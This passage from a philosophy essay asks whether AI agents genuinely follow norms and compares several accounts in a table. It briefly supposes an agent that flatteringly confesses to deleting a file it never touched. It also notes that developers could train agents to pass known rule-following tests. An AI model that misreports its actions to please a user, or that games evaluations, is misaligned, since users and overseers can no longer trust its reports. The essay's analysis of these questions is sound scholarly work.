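The user could also accuse the agent of deleting a file that it never touched. An agent trained to please her might apologize at once, but one that takes part in the practice, in Schlangen's sense, should check its records and dispute the charge. If it did delete the file, it should repair the damage and behave differently in later tasks, which is the self-correction that Sellars's criterion requires.

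Researchers could also alter whatever represents the rule inside the network, as with the grid-world agent's map, and see whether the agent's actions change to match. Sarma is right that representing a norm isn't the same as being able to enforce it. This test would show whether the representation has any effect on the agent's actions.

Developers could train an agent to pass any of these tests once they are known, so researchers would have to keep inventing new ones. Kripke's problem also remains, because any finite record of behavior fits more than one rule. But this is true of people too, and we still distinguish a colleague who follows a rule from one who conforms by habit. If an agent kept passing new tests, we could reasonably say that it follows the rule. Fenoglio would add that following a rule doesn't give the agent standing, and a philosopher who thinks that grasping a rule requires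 consciousness would want different evidence.

### How the accounts judge three systems

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, define an agent as a system that things can be "up to". It is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on what it has individually learned and achieved, how it can act, and its surroundings, all of which its actions change in turn. They concluded that the language models of the time weren't yet agents, and suggested that adding a memory of past events and tools for carrying out experiments might bring them closer to agency. Many systems built on language models now have memories and tools, so that conclusion may no longer hold.

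The table compares the accounts' verdicts on a thermostat, the coin-game agent and a current language-model agent. Sarma, Fenoglio and Fleig-Goldstein themselves reach their verdicts on language models. Many of the other entries come from applying an account's conditions to systems its author didn't discuss.

| Account | What a system needs | Thermostat | Coin-game agent | Current language-model agent |
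|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellars | To criticize and retrain itself by rules it grasps | No | No | Unclear: it does both in form, but may not grasp the rules |
| Sarma | Boundaries it won't trade, and an alarm that halts it | No | No | No |
| Fenoglio | A position in a practice of mutual assessment | No | No | No, though future institutions might change this |
| Schlangen | To offer and challenge norms as reasons, and to bear its commitments | No | No | It partly meets the first condition, but not the second |
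| Fleig-Goldstein | To keep doing its best by a norm as its limitations change | No | At most a very weak commitment | Yes, to a limited degree |
| Podschwadek | To endorse moral rules for reasons, with the option of rejecting them | No | No | Not shown |
| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | Actions and goals shaped by its own history, abilities and surroundings | No | No | No in 2024; open for agents with memory and tools |
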